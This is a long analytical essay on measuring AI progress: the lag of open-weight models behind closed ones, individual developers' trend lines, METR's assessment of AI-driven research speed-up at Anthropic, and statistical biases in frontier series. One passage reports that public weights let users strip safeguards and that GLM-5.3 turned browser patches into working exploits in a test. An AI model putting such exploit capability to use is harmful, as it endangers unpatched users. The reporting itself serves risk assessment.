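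The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14.2 points a year, gaining 8 points takes 6.8 months (own calculation), which is much closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one. The gap had changed a lot by September. When Kimi K3's weights came out, the difference between the best closed and open-weight scores fell from 10.5 points to 5.2 (own calculation).

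Epoch earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025. By its estimates, the lag has since grown slightly, but the two averages cover periods of very different lengths.

The lag is longer on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry and Lee, used a version of Epoch's index built only from cybersecurity benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the leading closed models had reached 171. GLM-5.3's score falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and two models released in April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

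The 6–7 month lag is measured back from October, but GLM-5.3 was released in August, according to Lambert's timeline. Counting back from its release to the April models that first beat its score gives a lag of roughly four months (own calculation). This is closer to the findings of the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose own cyber evaluations found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4–7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6–10 months.

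Raschka gives the lag both at release and on a later date. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured on a given day includes the time since the last open-weight record, so it is normally longer than the lag at release. Epoch's daily average also includes this time. With the September scores, the strict version of Epoch's rule gives a lag of 6.7 months for January to May 2026, while the three open-weight records set in those months had an average lag of 5.1 months at release (own calculations).

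On METR's time horizon, Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months. At a given date, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones, and Mozilla puts the closed models' doubling time at 5.5 months:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of horizons) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Mozilla estimates a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. I calculate that they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held, whereas Epoch's index shows them falling further behind. I'd put little weight on the catch-up estimate, because METR has tested few open-weight models and Mozilla calls its own calculation simplified.

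Forecasts of when the lag will reach zero have a poor record so far. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin used a chart of the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to predict that a frontier open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### What the open-weight series is for

The overall frontier shows what the best model on sale can do, but its developer sets the conditions of use and can change them. For a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, or a government that wants to know which abilities will soon be beyond any company's control, the right series is the open-weight one, because it covers models that people can download, modify and keep.

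The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the lag matters for security because once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. The lag is therefore a warning period of some months, after which open-weight models will probably do what closed models can do now, without the same protections. On three of the institute's new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026, which makes the warning period about five months in this case. Bogaart and colleagues give an example of the danger. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

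A running maximum also suits open-weight models better than closed ones. If a company withdraws a closed model, the running maximum still includes its score, even though the model is no longer available. People can keep using copies of an open-weight model, so the best score available from open models can't fall.

Not everyone can run every open-weight model, however. Moonshot describes Kimi K3 as being in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too large for a home computer. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match frontier performance within a year or less. If the question is what individuals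 can run at home, the record series should include only models that fit on consumer hardware, and its lag will be longer than the ones above.

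## What do single developers' lines show that the overall maximum hides?

Three companies set the 13 records behind Epoch AI's reasoning line, so its slope of 14 points a year may not describe any one of them. Each company has its own running maximum, the highest score among its own models so far. The overall maximum on any date is the highest of these:

overall maximum = max(company 1's maximum, company 2's maximum, …)

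On a chart, the overall maximum is the upper edge of several developers' lines.

### Three invented companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each improve by 10 points once a year, and Birch always releases six months after Alder. A third company, Cedar, starts well behind them and improves by 14 points a year.

| Date | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Overall maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 | | | 100 |
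| April 2023 | | | 85 | 100 |
| July 2023 | | 105 | | 105 |
| January 2024 | 110 | | | 110 |
| April 2024 | | | 99 | 110 |
| July 2024 | | 115 | | 115 |
| January 2025 | 120 | | | 120 |
| April 2025 | | | 113 | 120 |
| July 2025 | | 125 | | 125 |

The overall maximum rises 10 points a year, the same rate as Alder and Birch, but in steps of 5 points every six months, so it looks smoother than either company's progress. It can also hide one company's failure. If Alder had cancelled its January 2024 model, the company would have gone two years without progress, but a line through the remaining five records would still rise exactly 10 points a year.

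Cedar's line is the steepest of the three, but Cedar never leads in this period, so none of its models are in the record series. If all three companies keep their current pace, Cedar will set its first record in April 2027. Once it is consistently ahead, the overall maximum will rise 14 points a year instead of 10, even though no company has sped up. A trailing company can also double its pace for a year or more without affecting the overall maximum.

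### Who set Epoch's records

The three companies shared the non-reasoning records fairly evenly, but OpenAI set most of the reasoning records (own calculations):

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning records | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning records | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Days holding the reasoning record, to 1 September 2026 | 596 | 39 | 84 |

OpenAI held the reasoning record 83% of the time. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days in spring 2025, and its Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days that autumn. Both leads ended when OpenAI set a new record.

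Counting records makes the other two companies look further behind than they were. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 in February 2026, less than 0.1 points below the record at the time, and OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex the same day. Without its Pro versions, OpenAI would hold 8 of 11 reasoning records (own calculation).

### The developers' own slopes

A developer's own record series contains each model that beat all the company's earlier ones, whether or not it led the world. These are least-squares fits to the September scores (own calculations, apart from Epoch's line):

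| Series | Models | Slope, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's reasoning line, all developers | 13 | 14.2 |
| OpenAI, o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 | 9 | 15.5 |
| Anthropic, without Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 14.0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 15.8 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6 | 12.4 |
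| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5 | 9.7 |

OpenAI's slope nearly equals the overall slope because the two series share ten models. Anyone who extends Epoch's line is therefore mostly forecasting that OpenAI will keep up its pace, or that another developer will take the lead and progress at the same pace.

Anthropic's line is slightly steeper than OpenAI's, by 1.4 points a year, but the standard errors are about 1.5 for Anthropic and 0.8 for OpenAI (own calculation), so the data don't establish that Anthropic improved faster. Google DeepMind's slope is very uncertain, since adding or removing one model at either end changes it by several points a year.

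Anthropic fell behind and then overtook every other developer, while the overall maximum kept rising. From late February to late September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 5.1 points and the overall record by 7.3. From then until Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points and the overall record by 12.5 (own calculations). Google DeepMind led the index with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and then fell behind. Its best score rose by only 4.1 points in the next nine months, partly because the table has no new Gemini Pro model after February 2026, only cheaper Flash models.

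### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has a much richer line for its own models, including measurements of models that outsiders have never used. METR used this data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR worked from Anthropic's records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

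The capability series is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that it uses Epoch's method with extra data from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. According to an online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Only sparse data connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's published scores.

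The assessment covers both public and unreleased Anthropic models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists four unreleased models from METR's appendix. One is from 2022, and Anthropic trained the other three, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Model 4 has an AECI score of 178.6, higher than the public models Claude Opus 5.5 (174.5) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (172.5).

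METR compared Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

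The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to fit. The estimate also depends on what METR assumes about how task difficulty is distributed, and most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

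Anthropic's slow stretch in 2025 adds to the doubt. In Epoch's public table, its best score rose at only 8.6 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (own calculation). A low starting pace makes any later pace look faster, and Brinsa lists this among the reasons the true change could be smaller.

### How much of the change comes from AI

METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions are additive, a company that has doubled its pace would, without AI, still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before (own calculation). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thought other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

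Readers can't check this attribution. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify.

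The remaining evidence is mixed. dprkay (2026) observes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major factor, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. People can finish their own tasks much faster and still have to wait for training runs.

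### Why the question needs one developer's line

The overall maximum mixes several companies' results, so on its own it can't show whether AI is speeding up research at any one of them. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the record passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. A steeper overall line could mean that companies sped up or, as with Cedar, that a company already improving faster took the lead.

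The possible causes also belong to particular companies. An analyst needs to compare a company's progress with its own compute, staff and use of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the calculation works. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up:

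growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth. It must therefore grow more than twice as fast as before:

required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 2 + (compute growth / earlier algorithmic growth)

Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly 2.5 to 3 times. This corresponds to compute contributing between 50% and 100% as much growth as algorithms did (own calculation). Using another company's compute would give a different answer.

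Cotra then estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. The estimate depends on a very simple model of research, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for progress to speed up 2 to 3 times, which would require about 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Anthropic's safety policy also depends on a single developer's trend line. Cotra says one of the policy's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied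 a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed its early warning threshold.

### What release dates hide

A public release date is the day customers could first use a model, which may be long after the company finished it. If that delay stays constant, a trend line fitted to release dates has the right slope but is shifted later. If the delay shrinks over time, the line makes progress look faster than it was.

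Suppose a company finishes a model every January, each 10 points better than the last. It waits nine months before releasing the first, six months before the second and three months before the third. The releases come nine months apart, so the public line rises 13.3 points a year although the true rate is 10. In general,

public slope = true slope / (1 + yearly change in the delay)

Here the delay before release shrinks by a quarter of a year each year, so the apparent rate of progress is 10 / 0.75, or about 13.3, instead of 10. Progress stops looking faster than it is once the delay can't be cut any further. If delays grow instead, for example because of extra safety testing, progress looks slower than it is.

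Internal dates avoid this problem if analysts apply them consistently. Brinsa reports that METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. An analyst who dated new models that way but older ones by their public release would make recent progress look faster than it was.

Adding unreleased models can also change the apparent shape of the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that, with only public models, Anthropic's progress could still be described as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The recent internal models don't fit that description, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

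The public scores in Epoch's September table give only weak evidence on whether Anthropic's progress sped up. Anthropic's own records rise 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 18.5 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. But the second trend is fitted to only five models and has a standard error of about 4.5 points a year. Without Claude Fable 5, its slope falls to 14.3 and most of the apparent acceleration disappears (own calculations). Bogaart and colleagues caution that Claude Fable 5.2's high score in November is only one more data point.

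General indices may also underrate models that companies build for their own use. Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal work, scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, a lead of about a month. In a post on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz guesses that this score is too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal research model the usual range of general skills. If companies increasingly build such models, even a trend line that includes every internal model could understate the abilities that matter most for speeding up research.

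### When a company's line changes meaning

A single developer's line can mix different kinds of product. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025, with scores less than a point apart. Since then, Opus scores have risen 16.0 points a year and Sonnet scores 12.4 (own calculations), so a customer who always buys Sonnet has seen slower improvement than Anthropic's record series implies. New product lines also cause jumps. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier.

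dprkay redrew METR's chart to test how much this matters. With the Sonnet models left out and a jump allowed when the larger Mythos models arrived, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. This suggests that both a new tier and a faster pace contributed. With the Mythos models left out as well, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27–29 of the Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones at that rate without overtaking them, so dprkay suspects a temporary catch-up in which newer Opus models learn from Mythos. These are one commenter's fits to a handful of points, and the exact ratios deserve little weight.

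Methods also spread between companies, so a developer's line partly reflects other companies' research. DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first ones. Anthropic's best score rose 7.5 points in the four months from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model in Epoch's table. Much of that gain probably came from an approach that OpenAI had shown to work.

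Such borrowing can distort a comparison of one company's pace before and after a date. The 7.5-point jump falls in METR's earlier period, so it makes the historical pace look faster and the later acceleration look smaller. If Anthropic had adopted reasoning a year later, the same jump would have counted towards the acceleration. Data on the company's own compute and staff can't correct for this, because the idea came from outside. Comparing several developers' lines can help. If they all steepen within a few months, a shared method is a more likely cause than anything particular to one company.

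## Does the reported acceleration depend on how the frontier series is built?

Epoch AI's two frontier lines rise by 6 and 14 points a year, which suggests that the pace of progress more than doubled when reasoning models arrived. The case for this acceleration comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which built the frontier series in four ways and reached the same broad conclusion with each. The size of the acceleration depends on how the series is built, and a line through all released models shows no acceleration.

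### How Epoch tested for an acceleration

Epoch AI used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from models' answers to individual questions on tests such as FrontierMath
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML V2, a version of the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

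It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first score, and the other letters are constants that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | can jump, change or both |
| Line with an optional break | one line, or one that changes slope once | changes at most once |
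| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Flexible curves nearly always fit past scores better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of the following six months. It then added the next observation, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. It selected the curve with the lowest average error. Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead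 and working with a short history of data.

A curve's narrow win might depend on a single model. Epoch AI therefore repeated the ranking with each observation left out in turn or, for series with daily values, with each consecutive tenth of the data left out. A curve stayed on the list of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split predicted best across those three. It fits a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope roughly two to three times as steep afterwards. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the data are better evidence that progress sped up than of its current speed.

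On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that the test misses what recent training has improved, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

Testing on later scores doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI knew by April 2026 that reasoning models had been a turning point, and the reasoning split depends on that knowledge. Someone choosing curves in the summer of 2024 would have had no reason to include the split. The strong results of the other upward-bending curves therefore matter, because none of those curves requires specifying in advance when the change happened.

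### Four ways to prepare the data

The four preparations differ in which models they include and in how much each one counts:

| Preparation | Data points | What gets the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | one for each record | periods with many records |
| Named releases | one for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | periods with many flagships, including those behind the leader |
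| Daily maximum | one for each day, at the highest score so far | records that stood for a long time |
| Daily interpolated | one for each day, on straight lines drawn between records | each day equally, with pauses turned into gradual progress |

An invented example shows why the last two can disagree. Suppose the best model that companies can build improves by exactly 12 points a year. They release one in January 2021 that scores 100, and another in January 2022 that scores 112. From January 2023, when the score is 124, they release a new model every three months, each 3 points better than the last, until October 2024. The pace of improvement never changes, but a line through the daily maximum gets steeper:

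| Preparation | Slope in 2021–2022, points per year | Slope in 2023–2024, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Daily maximum | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Daily interpolated | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The daily maximum is a staircase. When a staircase has n equal steps, the slope of the line fitted to it is

fitted slope = true slope × (1 − 1/n²)

The fitted slope is 75% of the true slope with two steps and 98% with eight. An analyst who compared the two periods would report that progress had sped up by 31%, even though the only change was that companies released models more often.

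Epoch AI included interpolation because it removes this effect. But between records, the interpolated frontier is higher than the score of any model available at the time. At the end of October 2024, halfway between o1-mini and o1, the interpolated score is 139.7, about 3 points above any model then in Epoch's table (own calculation). Interpolation also does not remove the upward bias from noisy records, because the line still passes through them.

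The daily maximum repeats each record every day until a new model beats it, so records that stand longer get more weight. GPT-4 is one of the ten non-reasoning records, or 10% of the points in that record series, but it makes up 49% of the points in the daily maximum because it held the record for 352 of the 716 days between the first and last of those records (own calculation).

Epoch's September scores show how much the four preparations matter in practice (own calculations, except for the first row's rounded slopes, which match Epoch's):

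| Preparation | Non-reasoning, points per year | Reasoning, points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Daily maximum | 5.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Daily interpolated | 5.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| Named releases | 8.1 | 12.6 | 1.5 |

The reasoning line is steeper in every row, which agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion, but the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.8. The named releases give the smallest ratio because they include Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which scored 7 and 9 points below GPT-4 in 2023. Those low early scores make the non-reasoning line steeper. This row is also the least precise, because it depends on a judgment about which releases are main ones. It uses 9 non-reasoning and 18 reasoning models, and adding the updates Claude 2.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 leaves the ratio at about 1.5.

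### The typical release did not speed up

All four preparations of the data track leading models. Even the named releases come from only three companies at or near the frontier, so none of the preparations tests whether AI models in general began to improve faster.

Progress across all the models in the September table did not accelerate after o1-mini's release. A line fitted to the 88 models released before o1-mini rises 18.4 points a year, and a line fitted to the 142 models released from that day on rises 16.2 (own calculations). The earlier slope has a standard error of about 3 points a year, so the small drop is weak evidence of a slowdown, but these figures show no sign of a doubling.

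The two findings are compatible because the average release was already improving quickly while the frontier barely moved after GPT-4. "AI progress has accelerated" is therefore a claim about the best models. The same change may not apply to ordinary models, which matters when forecasting, for example, what a cheap model will do next year.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes these subjects natural targets for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results.

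### How often does a search for a break give a false alarm?

Noisy scores sometimes make progress appear to change pace when it hasn't. Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens using simulated models that improved at a steady rate up to a date the researchers chose and faster after it. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers left out scores close to zero or full marks. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a frontier line with one break, estimating both the date and the size of the break. They flagged an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a large enough factor.

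With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

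When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If the pace really changed in one out of five periods and the method never missed a change, only about 40% of its detections would be real (own calculation). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study, not as proof.

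On the real frontier, Epoch's reasoning records arrived 53 days apart on average (own calculation), so a detection within two to three months would usually depend on one or two new models.

On real scores, the same method placed a break in April 2024. The frontier rose 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, on the paper's own scale. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using ECI data from December 2021 onward, also dated the change to April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon, which it dated to October 2024.

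April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning records already rise 10.8 points a year, which may explain this timing. Part of the apparent effect of reasoning models may therefore be the end of GPT-4's long lead. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models can't distinguish the two explanations, because the slow year falls in the non-reasoning group.

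Other searches for a break also commonly fit only frontier models. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, includes a measure of how efficiently they use computing power for research. To find a break in this measure, it tries every release date with at least three models on each side and picks the date where two lines most improve on the fit of a single line, which is in December 2025. The fit covers models that were at the frontier when they were released, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. The chart also shows the open-weight models Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the fit excludes them, so this result too applies only to frontier models.

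### METR's doubling times

METR's trend also follows record-setting models. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Eleven of those 14 were state of the art on release. METR skipped some of the other 19 because they had been far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend. Others were no longer available or would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

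The doubling time depends heavily on where the series starts (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gives them):

| Models released from | Old tasks, days | New tasks, days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

For the longest series, METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is one reason the two figures hardly differ. For the shorter series, the new tasks lowered the early horizon estimates and raised the late ones, which makes progress look faster. The estimate fell by 35% for the original GPT-4 and by 57% for its November 2023 version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The two suites also cover slightly different sets of models, so the tasks may not explain the whole change.

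METR's comparison of old and new estimates lists 12 models with horizons on the old tasks, nine of which set a record within that list. Horizons double every 178 days when the trend is fitted to those nine, and every 181 days when Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are added (own calculations). The choice of models makes little difference here, but this is a weak test because all three added models were close to the frontier. The choice mattered more for METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. Bot Mutiny reports that this estimate fell considerably when other developers' models were added.

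Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans seems to matter less for the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through to the final estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short and the doubling time could change, but this possible bias remains untested.

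The scale may also have made 2024 look faster than it was, because of the easy stretch Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes in 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. That is 5.7 doublings, of which 2.3 fall below 30 minutes (own calculation), so some of the quick doublings since 2024 may have required little improvement. But by the same reasoning, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain rapid progress at horizons of several hours.

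In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements using public models. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Epoch AI's caution about subjects where a computer can't check the answer.

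### Does Claude Fable 5.2 show a new acceleration?

Epoch AI's September line can be tested on a model released after the line was fitted. Epoch AI published the line with a 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten if the trend continues. It calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the usual scatter of records around the line. For early November 2026, the predicted score is about 168, with an interval of 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174.

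That puts Fable 5.2 at the top of the interval. If the trend were steady, a score that high would occur about one time in 20. Records come every 53 days, or about seven times a year. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing above the interval, at least one would do so in about 30% of years (own calculation). People also notice a record that beats the forecast more than those that match it. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 earlier in the autumn, was comfortably inside the interval.

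One high score also isn't enough to tell a faster pace from a single jump. If the frontier had begun to rise twice as fast after Claude Fable 5 in June, it would have reached 173.8 by 9 November, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 scored. But an unusually good model on an unchanged trend, or an ordinary model with lucky benchmark results, would look the same. Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 reasoning records raises the slope only from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year (own calculations).

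The index has also shifted since September, which may have added up to 3 points to Fable 5.2's score. If it added the full 3, the score on the September scale would be about 171, well inside the interval.

The strength of this evidence depends on the correction. With the spread estimated from the upper half of Epoch's interval, a score of 174 is roughly four times as likely if the pace has doubled since June as if the old trend continues, while a score of 171 is about equally likely either way (own calculations). So Fable 5.2 is at best moderate evidence of a new acceleration, and possibly no evidence.

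More records will settle the question fairly soon. If the pace has doubled since June 2026, the frontier will be about 14 points above the September line by June 2027, which is more than twice the distance from the line to the top of Epoch's interval at the start of that year (own calculation).

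## Can the best models be tracked without the upward bias?

Statisticians and economists have several ways to correct a frontier for lucky scores, but the methods don't all estimate the same thing. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, distinguishes three problems that also arise with AI models. The top score can exceed the best model's true capability, it can exceed the true capability of the model that achieved it, and that model may not be the best one. With ten models, a true spread of τ = 1.5 points and noise of σ = 2, the top score is on average 1.5 points above the best model's capability and 2.5 points above that of the top-scoring model, which is on average 0.9 points weaker than the best model (own calculations).

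A method that gives the right answer for a frontier line can therefore be wrong for a judgment about one record-setting model.

### Counting only clear records

The simplest rule ignores narrow records. A model counts only if

score ≥ last counted record + m

where m is a margin set in advance. The rule estimates the same frontier as an ordinary record series, but with fewer steps.

Requiring a new model to beat the record by a margin removes many false records, but luck still inflates the scores of the records that remain. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the current record holder, and both scores have noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Without a margin, the new model sets a false record half the time, and its score is then 1.1 points too high on average. With a margin of 3 points, it sets a false record only 14% of the time, but its score is then 2.2 points too high on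 average (own calculations), because it needs more luck to beat the record by 3 points.

Requiring each new record to beat the previous one by 2 points cuts the 13 records on Epoch AI's reasoning line to eight and leaves the slope at 14.2 points a year (own calculation). It also creates new close calls, since Gemini 2.5 Pro misses the margin by 0.04 points and GPT-5.2 Pro clears it by 0.01.

A fixed margin doesn't account for how precisely each model was measured. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag improves on this because it is based on whether the leading model is significantly better, which depends on the uncertainty of both scores. The frontier slopes published by Epoch AI, METR, and Ho and colleagues use neither a fixed margin nor one based on uncertainty.

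### Averaging the top few models

Another option is to average the k highest scores in each period, such as a quarter, and fit the line to those averages:

frontier in a period = (highest score + … + kth-highest score) / k

Averaging the top few scores estimates the level of the leading group instead of the single best model. Luck matters less because the second- and third-highest scores are usually less inflated than the highest. With five equally good models and σ = 2, the highest score is too high by 2.3 points on average, the mean of the top two by 1.7, and the mean of the top three by 1.1 (own calculations).

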